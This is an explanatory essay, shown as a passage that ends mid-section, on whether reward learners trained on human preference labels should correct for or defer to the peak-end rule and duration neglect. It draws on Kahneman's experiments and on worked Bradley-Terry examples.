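# Whether reward learners should correct peak-end effects in human labels or defer to them

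## How judgments of whole episodes become a reward

In machine learning, a *reward learner* infers a reward function from human judgments. The reward function gives each step of behaviour a number, and the learner then acts, or trains a policy for acting, to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use reward learners when nobody can write the aim down as a formula. For example, few people could specify a good backflip or a helpful answer in code, though most can recognise one.

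These judgments often cover a whole episode, and people make them after it ends. Looking back, people judge an episode mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and very little by how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. Reward learning usually models a judgment as the sum of all the moments instead. A designer can treat the uneven weighting as an error and correct for it, or treat it as part of what people want and have the system pursue it.

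### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out a procedure that much current practice follows. An agent, in the paper a simulated robot or Atari player, acts in its environment and produces *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. The system shows a person pairs of short segments from these trajectories, and the person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. A neural network learns to predict the answers, and its output serves as the reward. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the sum of the predicted rewards, which yields new trajectories to compare.

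Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. With language models, people compare texts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. There is no correct answer to check the choice against, so the choice itself has to serve as the data.

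Each such answer is a *label*. (A label can also be a rating of a single trajectory, but comparisons are more common.) To get from labels to rewards, the learner needs a *label model*: an assumption about how a person's values turn into the answers they give. The standard one starts from the *partial return* of a trajectory, which is the sum of the rewards of its steps. For a trajectory σ with step rewards $r_1$ to $r_T$,

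$$G(\sigma) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T .$$

The probability that the person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is then a logistic function of the difference in partial return:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^2)\right]\right)} .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If the two returns are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either episode. If one return is higher by 1, the person picks that episode with a probability of about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) also divides the difference by a temperature, a constant that sets how noisy the labels are. The learner never observes the rewards, so it searches for the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable.

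The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Bradley-Terry reward modelling as a stage of the canonical pipeline for training on human feedback. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note that nearly all recent work assumes that preferences arise from partial return alone, which they think is a flawed assumption. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends before the impact, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it includes no damage, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. They propose scoring each segment by its *regret*, roughly how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, and in their data this predicts human preferences better. But regret is also a sum in which every step counts equally,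 so it does not account for peak-end effects.

That even weighting is a substantive assumption about how people judge clips. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their equation could be read as assuming that the human doesn't care when things happen in a clip. Bewley and Lecue (2021) add in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that the model assumes a person assesses each step independently and then adds up the assessments accurately, with equal weights. They cite the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt this when people watch video. They defend the sum because it is simple and mathematically convenient, and don't claim psychological support for it.

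### What people do instead of adding

The psychological work needs three terms. *Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels while it lasts. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad a person judges the episode to have been afterwards. *Total utility* is the value of the episode that results from adding up instant utility over its whole length. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, treat the first two as things to measure and total utility as a normative standard. Their summary of the experiments is that remembered utility lies close to the average of the peak and the end. In a slightly more general form, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

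$$V(\sigma) = w \, r_{\text{peak}} + (1 - w) \, r_T ,$$

where $r_{\text{peak}}$ is the value of the most intense moment, good or bad, and $r_T$ is the value of the last. The plain average is the case $w = 1/2$. Every moment that is neither the peak nor the end has a weight of zero. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found the peak-end effect large, and stronger than the effect of duration.

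*Duration neglect* means that an episode's length has little or no independent effect on how people later judge the whole episode (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993, *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*). Length can still matter indirectly, since a long unpleasant film may get worse as it runs and so have a worse peak or end. In a Toronto study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, colonoscopy patients rated their discomfort every minute and judged the whole procedure later. The procedures averaged 23 minutes, with a standard deviation of 13. The later judgments had a correlation of 0.03 with length and 0.67 with the peak-end average. How far the finding generalises is disputed. Ariely and Loewenstein challenged it, and Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) then wrote a *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*.

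*Temporal monotonicity* is the principle that adding a bad moment cannot improve an episode and adding a good one cannot worsen it. Fredrickson and Kahneman illustrate a violation with two series of discomfort ratings taken at five-minute intervals, 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4. Subjects reliably judged the longer series less aversive, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort to the shorter one. With discomfort counted as negative, the longer series has a worse sum (−19 versus −15) but a better peak-end average (−6 versus −8), and its peak-end score remains better for any $w$ below 1. People have also made real choices of this kind, most famously when deciding which of two painful cold-water hand immersions to repeat.

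Averaging produces the reversal because the weights must add up to one however long the episode is, a constraint that sums don't have. A new last moment takes its weight from the old last moment, so if the new one is milder, the average improves. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue for the sum as a standard using the example of a course of painful daily injections. Someone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure of suffering.

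Partial return has the same form as total utility. If step rewards stand for how good each moment feels, the standard label model assumes that people report total utility when they label, but the experiments suggest that they report remembered utility. Part of this discrepancy can stay hidden in a dataset. Knox and colleagues assume that the two segments in a pair are equally long, and such pairs can't show whether labelers neglect duration, although labelers still give extra weight to peaks and ends.

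### Ignoring, correcting and deferring

A reward learner needs a rule for combining moments both in its label model, to explain the judgments it has received, and in its objective, to specify what the agent should maximise. The standard method uses the same sum in both, which makes them easy to mistake for a single assumption. Bewley and Lecue, for example, use one equation to fit summed step rewards to the preference labels and another to set the agent's objective, which is to maximise the sum of those rewards over the episodes it brings about. The mathematics does not require a designer to use the same rule for both, since the first use is a hypothesis about how people judge and the second is a decision about what is worth pursuing.

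With labels that follow the peak-end rule, this leaves three treatments to consider.

| Treatment | Rule in the label model | Rule in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Sum | Sum |
| Correcting | Peak-end | Sum |
| Deferring | Peak-end | Peak-end |

*Ignoring* means fitting a sum of rewards to the labels as if they reflected the sum. *Correcting* means using the peak-end rule only to interpret the labels, and then maximising the sum of the moment values recovered with its help. *Deferring* means taking the peak-end value itself as what the person wants and maximising that. (The remaining combination, a sum in the label model and a peak-end objective, has little to recommend it: if the labels did reflect the sum, there would be no peak-end judgment to defer to.)

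Suppose a person prefers an episode with discomfort levels 2-5-8-4 to one with 2-5-8. A learner that ignores the peak-end rule can account for this only by treating the extra moment of discomfort as good. A correcting learner and a deferring learner can both treat that moment as bad, and can assign the same value to every other moment, but the correcting learner will give the person the shorter episode and the deferring learner will give them the longer one.

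The choice between correcting and deferring matters only if the person's labels follow the peak-end rule, which is an empirical question. Whether to correct them is a question about value, and someone can be quite unsure about that even when they are confident about the empirical question.

Published systems already include parts of these treatments. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses an idea motivated by the peak-end rule in its label model. Its data are moments when a person steps in to correct the system. One of its two hypotheses is that perceived value rises to a local peak and then falls until the person intervenes. The learner estimates where the peak was and turns the fall into preference pairs. This model is only loosely related to the formula above.

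Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, build the peak-end rule into the objective. Their scheduler for multi-step AI workflows allocates a fixed computing budget to raise a score that includes a weighted combination of the best turn and the average of the last two. They chose this form themselves rather than learning a reward from labels. Their formula takes the highest-quality turn as the peak, so a disastrous turn in the middle does not lower that term, although a separate penalty for frustration may account for it. They write that most alignment methods treat temporal weighting as a bias to correct within reward modelling. That seems too generous, because most methods ignore the weighting if Knox and colleagues are right about the partial-return assumption.

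### Whose experience the label is about

Kahneman describes the conflict between the two ways of valuing an episode as one between two selves, which are two perspectives of one person. The *experiencing self* lives through each moment, and Shortform's *Duration Neglect*, a summary of his account, associates it with adding up happiness over time. The *remembering self* looks back, judges the whole episode, and often chooses what to do next. In his terms, a label given after an episode comes from the remembering self, and a corrected objective serves the experiencing self.

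That description fits only some labels. A passenger who rates a ride in a self-driving car, a patient who judges a treatment, and a user who scores a chatbot conversation at its end have all lived through what they are judging. Their labels are *own-experience labels*. If such a label gives no weight to twenty dull or painful minutes, the labeller is the person who lived through them. The label can also be checked against the labeller's reports of how they feel during the episode. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of people annotating their own emotions, uses the peak-end bias in retrospective annotations and asks for labels mainly around the moments where feeling peaks or turns.

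The contractors who compared clips of simulated robots gave *spectator labels*, meaning that they judged an agent's performance from outside. Someone paid to grade the transcript of another person's chat does the same. Bewley and Lecue treat watching a video as an experience that the peak-end rule can distort. They showed their clips side by side on an endless loop, with no time limit, partly to weaken the effect. But the reward isn't supposed to measure the viewer's boredom or interest, and the viewer has no experiencing self with a stake in the robot's steps.

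Spectators can still follow the peak-end rule. The subjects who compared 2-5-8 with 2-5-8-4 were judging a stranger's discomfort, and peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in their evaluations, while duration added 3%. The physicians in the Toronto study behaved similarly: their view of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of 0.05 with the length of the procedure. In cases like these, the experience belongs to someone other than the labeller, and correcting the label would protect the patient from the doctor's way of judging.

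With a simulated robot, no such person exists, so the argument for correcting labels has to rest on the quality of the performance. Whether that quality is a sum over steps depends on the task. If an Atari game awards points throughout play, a peak-end label can give a wrong impression of the total score. A backflip has no running score, so a viewer who judges it mostly by the landing may be right.

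## When a weight on peaks and ends is a memory effect and when it is something else

Suppose someone scores a twenty-minute ride in a self-driving car, and her score depends mostly on one hard brake and on the parking. She may have overlooked the rest of the ride, in which case a correction would restore something she would have wanted to count. But she may also have taken the clumsy parking as a sign that the car had stopped somewhere unsafe. Or she may think that one near-collision outweighs any amount of smooth driving, or have understood the question as "how bad did it get?". All of these produce labels that give heavy weight to the peak and the end, so a learner that corrects them all in the same way will sometimes remove valid information.

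### The experiments behind the rule

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes, with much the same content, and each viewer saw some films in the short version and others in the long one. While watching, viewers moved a sliding knob to record how they felt, and afterwards they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues report in *Back to Bentham?* that the average of the peak and end readings had a mean correlation of 0.77 with the later ratings of pleasant films and 0.69 with those of unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the correlation between length and the later ratings was 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones.

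The series 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 come from a slightly earlier study of how people judge a stranger's discomfort. Varey and Kahneman (1992) told subjects that someone had given these ratings during an unpleasant experience, such as exposure to loud drilling. They varied the series' length, average intensity and trend. Length had a statistically significant effect on the judgments, but it was very small compared with the effect of peak and end.

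Neither experiment asked people to act on their judgments, but *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports one that did. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant but less painful for most of them. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and which hand was used for each. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of them (69%) chose the longer one, although anyone who wanted only to minimise pain would have chosen the shorter one.

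The choice seems to have depended on whether the student felt the relief. Students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14, and their average ratings at the 60-second mark were nearly identical in the two trials, at 8.44 and 8.34. Of the 21 students whose discomfort then fell by two points or more, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who reported little or no fall. The peak-end rule predicts this, since the two trials had about the same peak and end for the second group. The groups are small, though, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. The experimenters also worried that the dial might draw attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

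Redelmeier and Kahneman studied the question in colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital, whose procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Immediately afterwards and again a month later, patients rated the total pain, ranked the colonoscopy among other unpleasant events such as stubbing a toe, and said whether they would rather repeat it or have a barium enema. All these measures showed the same pattern. For 53 patients, an observer rather than the patient estimated the discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later judgments. The physicians' overall ratings followed the same rule and correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own. Since the study was observational, patients with long procedures may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded. A later randomised trial deliberately lengthened the procedure, and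 patients judged the longer version less harshly.

### Forgetting or not attending

Fading memory can't be the whole explanation for the weight people put on peaks and ends. The middle of a colonoscopy may have faded by the time a patient judges it a month later, but Varey and Kahneman's subjects were judging a short series of numbers about somebody else, so they had no experience to remember.

When asked which of the two cold-water trials had lasted longer, 17 of the 32 students answered correctly, nine reported no difference and six picked the shorter one. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choices, compared with 0.80 for their comparison of overall discomfort. One student, on comparing the two durations, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues conclude that duration neglect is a matter of attention, since the students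 had the information but did not use it.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues propose that people construct a representative moment and let it stand for the whole episode. They compare this moment to a collage because it combines several instants, including the peak and the end. The episode's length does not affect the representative moment, even when the person knows the length exactly. Yet everyone agrees that length is relevant once someone draws their attention to it.

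*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports a similar pattern in three studies where people rated descriptions of whole lives. They rated a wonderful life higher when it ended abruptly than when it continued for some mildly pleasant years, and they rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years were added. The raters had not lived these lives themselves, and they again gave no weight to duration.

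A designer who wants better labels therefore needs to know which of the two is at work. If labellers have forgotten the middle of a trajectory, replaying it should help. If they can see the middle but leave it out of their judgment, a replay may change nothing, but a question that directs their attention to it might help. There is some evidence that questions can have this effect. Rinot and Zakay (1999) played people a series of annoying sounds, and those who had to estimate each sound's duration as well as its annoyance gave more weight to duration in their overall judgments. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, cite this as evidence that the focus of attention matters.

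Forgetting and inattention can both count as memory effects for the purpose of correction, because in both cases the labeller leaves out of the label information that they have or once had and would call relevant if asked. The other explanations below do not fit that description.

### How much weight is left after the average

The strongest general evidence for the peak-end rule is the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, which pools 174 effect sizes. The peak-end measure correlated with later judgments at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). Peak and end predicted judgments better than the episode's beginning, least intense part, trend or variability, and duration had essentially no effect. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak-end measure.

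Ranking two equally long clips by average or by sum gives the same order. So for such clips, the standard label model may do almost as well as a peak-end model in typical data, and the two models will differ mainly on trajectories with an unusual peak or ending.

It also makes the best-known demonstrations harder to interpret. Someone who judges the discomfort in 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 by averaging gets 5 and 4.75, and so prefers the longer series without giving any special weight to its peak or end. Ariely and Loewenstein imagine a person who instead adds up all the discomfort and then adds the final change, so that getting worse at the end raises the total and getting better lowers it. This person is fully sensitive to duration but still prefers 2-5-8-4, because its total is 15 and the total for 2-5-8 is 18.

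The table gives the scores for that pair and for two further pairs chosen to tell the rules apart. Higher scores are worse.

| Rule | 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 | 2-2-8-4 and 8-8-8-4 | 5-5-5 and 5-5-5-5-5-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 and 19 | 16 and 28 | 15 and 30 |
| Sum plus final change | 18 and 15 | 12 and 24 | 15 and 30 |
| Plain average | 5 and 4.75 | 4 and 7 | 5 and 5 |
| Peak-end average | 8 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 |

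If someone prefers pain ratings of 2-5-8-4 to 2-5-8, that rules out only the idea that they judge by total pain. Someone who strictly follows the peak-end rule will also be indifferent between 2-2-8-4 and 8-8-8-4, which is a much stranger claim about a person. This second pair separates people who neglect duration from people who merely like things to improve. The cold-water experiment resembles the first pair. Its longer trial had a milder ending, a lower average and an improving trend, so we can't tell from the students' choice which of these they responded to.

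Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, controlled for the average directly, and over a much longer period. They asked 1,889 people how happy they felt at four or five random times a day for four weeks, and collected 131,575 reports. At the end they asked for a retrospective judgment, and checked whether the happiest report and the last report helped predict it once the model included the average.

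For the statement "In general, I feel happy", the peak and end of people's reports added slightly to what the mean explained. The mean had a standardised weight of 0.52, the peak 0.13 and the end 0.14, and adding the peak and end raised the variance explained from 45.7% to 48.1%. For a statement about the past four weeks, the last report had a weight of 0.10 and the peak had no detectable effect. When the researchers asked people to estimate their own average response, neither the single best moment nor the last one had a detectable effect, although people's best week still did. Overall, 10 of the 18 peak and end effects they tested were significant.

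These weights are far smaller than the laboratory results would lead us to expect. This may be partly because a month of ordinary life consists of many episodes and has no obvious shape. Scharbert and colleagues point out that peaks and ends are strongly correlated with the mean, so studies that don't control for the mean can't show that people rely on peaks and ends too much. Their study can't test duration neglect, because everybody judged about the same four weeks. It suggests that if a system asks its users for a monthly rating, the rating will mostly reflect how things went on average, and peaks and ends will have a modest effect that depends on the wording of the question.

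Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues allowed for exceptions to the peak-end rule. They expected duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipate, and they suspected that the opening moments sometimes dominate. They also described cases in which the peak doesn't affect the evaluation, such as when someone hopes for a good outcome for a while and is then disappointed.

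### When the end shows what comes next

The last state of a trajectory often determines what can happen afterwards. A labeller who gives it extra weight may be thinking ahead, and Knox and colleagues found evidence of this in their preference data: the values of a segment's first and last states affected which segment people preferred, independently of partial return. Their regret model includes both. When each action has a certain result, the regret of a segment σ is

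$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[ G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards. If two segments start in the same state and have the same partial return, the one that leaves the agent in a better position has the lower regret. Each step still counts equally, but a step that takes the agent towards a bad state counts as a bad step even if nothing unpleasant has happened yet.

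The clip of a car that speeds towards a brick wall shows how far this can diverge from the peak-end rule. It shows no damage at its peak or at its end, so judged by damage alone it wins under that rule just as it does under the sum. Viewers who prefer the clip with the scrape do so because they can see where the speeding car is heading. (A passenger in the speeding car is a different case. Her terror in the last second is part of how that second feels, so the peak-end rule could explain her verdict as well.)

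An experimenter can distinguish a memory effect from thinking about consequences by keeping the last moment the same and changing what follows from it. For example, two clips could end with the same smooth movement of a robot arm putting down a cup, in the middle of a table in one clip and at the very edge in the other. Any difference in the labels would have to come from looking ahead. The experimenter could also tell labellers that the episode ends there and the simulator resets. This should reduce any extra weight that comes from thinking about consequences but leave a memory effect in place.

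By this test, the cold-water experiment is a fairly clear case of a memory effect, since the half minute of slightly warmer water opened up no new possibilities for the student. The colonoscopies are less clear. A patient whose procedure ends in severe pain may reasonably wonder whether something has gone wrong, and the observational data can't rule out that this worry affected some of the judgments. The question about being happy "in general" may have a similar problem. A bad last week is also the most recent evidence about how someone's life is going, so giving it extra weight could be sensible.

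### When the worst moment really is most of the value

A crash can dominate the label of a drive because it accounts for most of the drive's total reward. Suppose a trajectory has ten steps, nine with a reward of −1 and a crash with a reward of −100. The sum is −109, and the crash accounts for 92% of it. A labeller who adds up the rewards perfectly will look like someone who only notices peaks.

Comparisons between trajectories that share the same worst moment can help show whether a labeller adds up the steps or follows the peak-end rule. If both drives include one crash and one of them also includes several scrapes, a labeller who adds will prefer the drive without the scrapes, but under the peak-end rule the scrapes make no difference unless one of them comes last. Comparing a drive that has a crash with one that doesn't won't help much, because in the Bradley-Terry model a difference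 of 100 already makes the safe drive practically certain to win, whatever happens in the other nine steps. The label therefore contains almost no information about how the person weighs those steps.

Repeating the crash is another good test. If a second crash of the same severity replaces an ordinary step, the sum falls from −109 to −208, but the peak-end average stays at −50.5 as long as the drive still ends on an ordinary step. An experimenter could also move a single crash from the middle of the drive to its last step, which leaves the sum unchanged but lowers the peak-end average to −100. That comparison needs care, because a crash that the car drives away from is less serious than one that ends the journey, and labellers may rate it accordingly.

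The classic experiments are useful here because their stakes were low. The coldest second of a minute in cold water is not a catastrophe that makes the other 59 irrelevant, so the weight people give to peaks needs another explanation. That is a reason to expect the same weighting in labels of ordinary trajectories. In domains with rare disasters, such as driving or medicine, a strong dependence on the worst moment is much weaker evidence of a bias.

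### When the labeller answers a question about intensity

Ariely and Loewenstein argue that duration neglect in ratings may reflect a sensible reading of the question. If a colleague asks how a trip to the Grand Canyon was, it would be misleading to answer "wonderful" merely because two weeks of slightly better than average days add up to a lot. The colleague wants to know what a visit is like and will decide separately how long to stay. Ariely and Loewenstein add that a total is an odd thing to ask for in some domains. Few people could say what the total windiness of a morning was, and total pain may be nearly as unfamiliar. People also tend to rate things against others of the same kind, comparing a short commute with other commutes rather than with a drive across the country, and this too hides the effect of length.

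Fredrickson and Kahneman had anticipated part of this objection. In a second experiment, they asked viewers to help minimise the overall unpleasantness of a compilation tape for future subjects by ranking the films on how much each would add to it. Length still made no difference. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that viewers may have assumed the researchers would choose each clip's length, in which case ranking the films by average unpleasantness was the most helpful answer.

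They then tested the idea in four experiments with the same 27 annoying sounds, which lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some sounds stayed at one level and others rose or fell. In the first experiment, people rated each sound by itself, as in most earlier studies. The second group named the lowest payment for which they would listen to the sound again. The third group rated each sound against a standard sound they had heard repeatedly, and the fourth chose whether to hear the sound or the standard again. The table shows the average standardised weight of each feature.

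| Task | Duration | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a sound by itself | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Naming a price | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Rating against a standard | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Choosing | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Duration counted for more than twice as much whenever people had to compare or decide. In the last three tasks it weighed about as much as peak and end, though such comparisons depend on how widely the experimenters varied each feature. In all four experiments people preferred sounds that improved towards the end, though this preference was slightly weaker when they named a price.

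I think these results are good evidence that the intensity reading explains much of duration neglect in ratings, but much weaker evidence that it explains the weight on peaks and ends.

To check whether labels report intensity, a designer can ask the same people to make a decision in which a longer episode would be worse for them, such as which of two episodes they would go through again or how much they would pay to avoid one. If length affects their decisions but not their ratings, the ratings were probably reports of intensity. Changing a single word in the rating question may not be enough. Ariely and Loewenstein asked 30 of their participants whether they would have answered differently if the question had said "total" instead of "overall", and 28 said no.

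### Labels given to agents

Most preference-based reward learning uses comparisons, so it is closer to the choosing task than to the rating task. The evidence from annoying sounds suggests that comparisons would make labellers more sensitive to length than ratings do, but leave their preference for good endings largely unchanged.

Bewley and Lecue showed labellers looping side-by-side videos to weaken the peak-end effect. Looping should reduce forgetting, since labellers can rewatch the middle as often as they like. It may do less about inattention, given that Varey and Kahneman's subjects followed the peak-end rule even when they had nothing to remember. Bewley and Lecue's labels can't reveal duration neglect, because all their episodes have the same length.

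The way the method assigns credit would also pass any remaining effect into the rewards. Bewley and Lecue estimate a quality score for each whole trajectory, then divide it equally among the time steps. They call this the weakest assumption available when nobody knows which steps were responsible. If one spectacular moment produced the label, the uneventful steps around it get as much credit as the moment itself, and only comparisons with other trajectories can distinguish them.

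*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* tests a different kind of peak-based assumption on 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The paper compares its peak-and-drop hypothesis, in which perceived value rises before it falls, with one in which value falls steadily until the person steps in.

The steady decline did better than peak-and-drop in the tuning experiments. When the learned values were used to infer the person's goal, the inferred distribution over goals was closer to the target with the steady decline (an error of 0.159) than with peak-and-drop (0.239). When they were used to predict how soon the person would intervene, the predictions were off by an average of 0.94 seconds with the steady decline and 1.11 seconds with peak-and-drop. The paper reports that a model combining the steady decline with information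 from the corrections was significantly better than peak-and-drop on both tasks, but not significantly different from the steady decline alone.

This is only weak evidence against the peak-end rule in labels. Someone who interrupts a robot is reacting to what it is doing at that moment and has no finished episode to look back on. The peak-and-drop model also has to estimate where each hidden peak lies, so it may have lost partly because it is harder to fit. PREFAB, the emotion-annotation study, comes closer to the retrospective case, but it uses the peak-end bias to choose which moments to ask about, which is different from measuring how much those moments count in a judgment of the whole.

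A more direct test would have people label pairs of agent trajectories in which the worst moment, the last moment and the length vary independently, with the average held constant where possible. Half the labellers could see each trajectory once and the other half could replay it freely, to separate forgetting from inattention. Some pairs would need endings that look alike but lead to different futures, and others would need the same worst moment. Labellers should then see the two profiles written out and say whether they want to change their answer. If they do, they had probably left out something they cared about. If they don't, the weighting may be part of what they value.

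## What ignoring, correcting and deferring each do to the learned reward

Suppose a patient compares two procedures, one with discomfort levels 2-5-8 and one with 2-5-8-4, the two series that Varey and Kahneman gave their subjects. Let the instant utility of each moment be minus its discomfort. The utilities then sum to −15 for the shorter procedure and −19 for the longer one, while the peak-end averages are −8 and −6. The patient labels procedures by their peak-end averages, with the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model and a temperature of 1. The longer procedure's average is higher by 2, so the patient prefers it in about 88% of comparisons.

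A learner receives these labels and the discomfort level at every step, but not how good or bad any level is. It has to find a reward $r(d)$ for each level $d$.

### Fitting a sum to peak-end labels

A learner that ignores the peak-end rule explains the labels by the difference between two sums. Both procedures contain a 2, a 5 and an 8, so the rewards of those moments cancel, whatever they are:

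$$G(2\text{-}5\text{-}8\text{-}4) - G(2\text{-}5\text{-}8) = r(4).$$

This difference has to be 2 for the learner to predict that the patient picks the longer procedure 88% of the time. The learner therefore gives discomfort 4 a reward of +2, although the patient experiences it as −4. More labels of the same pair only make the estimate of +2 more precise. If the patient always picked the longer procedure, the best-fitting reward would grow without limit.

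A labeller who judges by the plain average instead of the peak-end rule also produces a fitted reward with the wrong sign. This labeller rates the longer procedure 0.25 higher, which gives a reward of +0.25, an eighth of the size of the reward under the peak-end rule.

Other comparisons change the estimate. In each pair below, the second procedure is the first followed by one more moment at 4, so the sums always differ by $r(4)$. The effect on the peak-end average depends on the earlier moments.

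| Pair | Change in peak-end average | Patient prefers the longer | $r(4)$ fitted to this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 | +2 | 88% | +2 |
| 2-5-8-4 and 2-5-8-4-4 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 and 2-4 | −2 | 12% | −2 |

If the designer collects equal numbers of comparisons of the first two pairs, the learner has to fit a single reward to both, although the patient picks the longer procedure 88% of the time in the first pair and 50% in the second. Its best fit predicts the average, 69%, for both, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.8. If the designer collects nine comparisons of the second pair for each one of the first, the reward falls to about 0.15. With equal numbers of all three pairs, it falls to zero. The patient's experience of discomfort 4 is the same throughout, so these differences come entirely from the designer's choice of comparisons.

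In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the next comparisons come from the agent's own behaviour. An agent whose learned reward for discomfort 4 is positive will produce long stretches of it, which people will then label. Suppose the new comparisons are between one extra moment at 4 and ten. The patient is indifferent, because the peak and the end are the same. Fitting this indifference together with an equal number of comparisons of the original pair lowers $r(4)$ to about 0.02. That is much closer to the true value but still positive, so an agent with no other reason to stop will behave as before. Only comparisons in which a 4 makes the peak or the end worse can push the reward below zero.

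Recent work still fits summed rewards to judgments of whole episodes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, uses clinical narratives to score whole courses of treatment, which differ in length. It turns the scores into pairwise preferences and fits a reward to each time step so that the sums reproduce those preferences. If the narratives emphasize the patient's worst hours and final condition, a moderately ill state could get too high a reward for the same reason as discomfort 4. But the narratives may not have that emphasis, and in sepsis the final condition may well deserve most of the weight.

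*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) fits a discounted sum to comparisons of clips of a simulated off-road robot. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step counts for 10% less than the one before it, and the label model gives the end the least weight. In the patient's case, this would make the error larger, because the added fourth moment would count for only 0.729 of its reward and the learner would need a reward of about 2.7 to explain the same labels. The method also penalises sharp changes in reward between consecutive steps, which would tend to spread a brief peak over its neighbours.

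### Pairs of equal length

Designers can avoid the comparison of 2-5-8 with 2-5-8-4 by showing labelers only pairs of equal length, as Knox and colleagues assume. But the weight labelers put on peaks and ends can still reverse the learned values.

Suppose the patient compares 8-5-2 with 2-2-8. The peak is 8 in both, but the first ends at 2 and the second at 8, so their peak-end averages are −5 and −8. The patient prefers the first about 95% of the time, although it contains more discomfort in total (15 against 12). In the difference between the sums, the 8 cancels and so does one of the 2s:

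$$G(8\text{-}5\text{-}2) - G(2\text{-}2\text{-}8) = r(5) - r(2) = 3.$$

The learner assigns a higher reward to discomfort 5 than to discomfort 2. An agent trained on this reward will hold the patient at a steady 5 if it can choose between that and a steady 2.

Comparing segments of equal length also causes a problem for agents that can decide when an episode ends. Adding the same constant to every reward raises both sums in a pair by the same amount, so the predicted labels don't change. The labels therefore can't determine whether one more step is worth taking, and the agent's decision to stop will depend on a constant set by the network's starting values or by later rescaling.

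A fitted sum may still rank most of the collected trajectories correctly, since the peak and the end of an ordinary episode tend to correlate with its average. But policy training searches for trajectories with an unusually high fitted sum, so it will favour any state with an inflated reward.

### Three policies after the same peak

The patient has just gone through 2-5-8, and the 8 was unavoidable. The agent can now stop the procedure or add steps at discomfort 4, up to a limit of ten.

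The correcting and deferring learners begin in the same way, by fitting the labels with a peak-end model. The patient's 88% preference for the longer procedure now implies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(8) + r(4)\right] - r(8) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(4) - r(8)\right] = 2,$$

so discomfort 4 is better than discomfort 8 by 4, which is correct. With comparisons involving other levels, the learners can recover the remaining gaps too.

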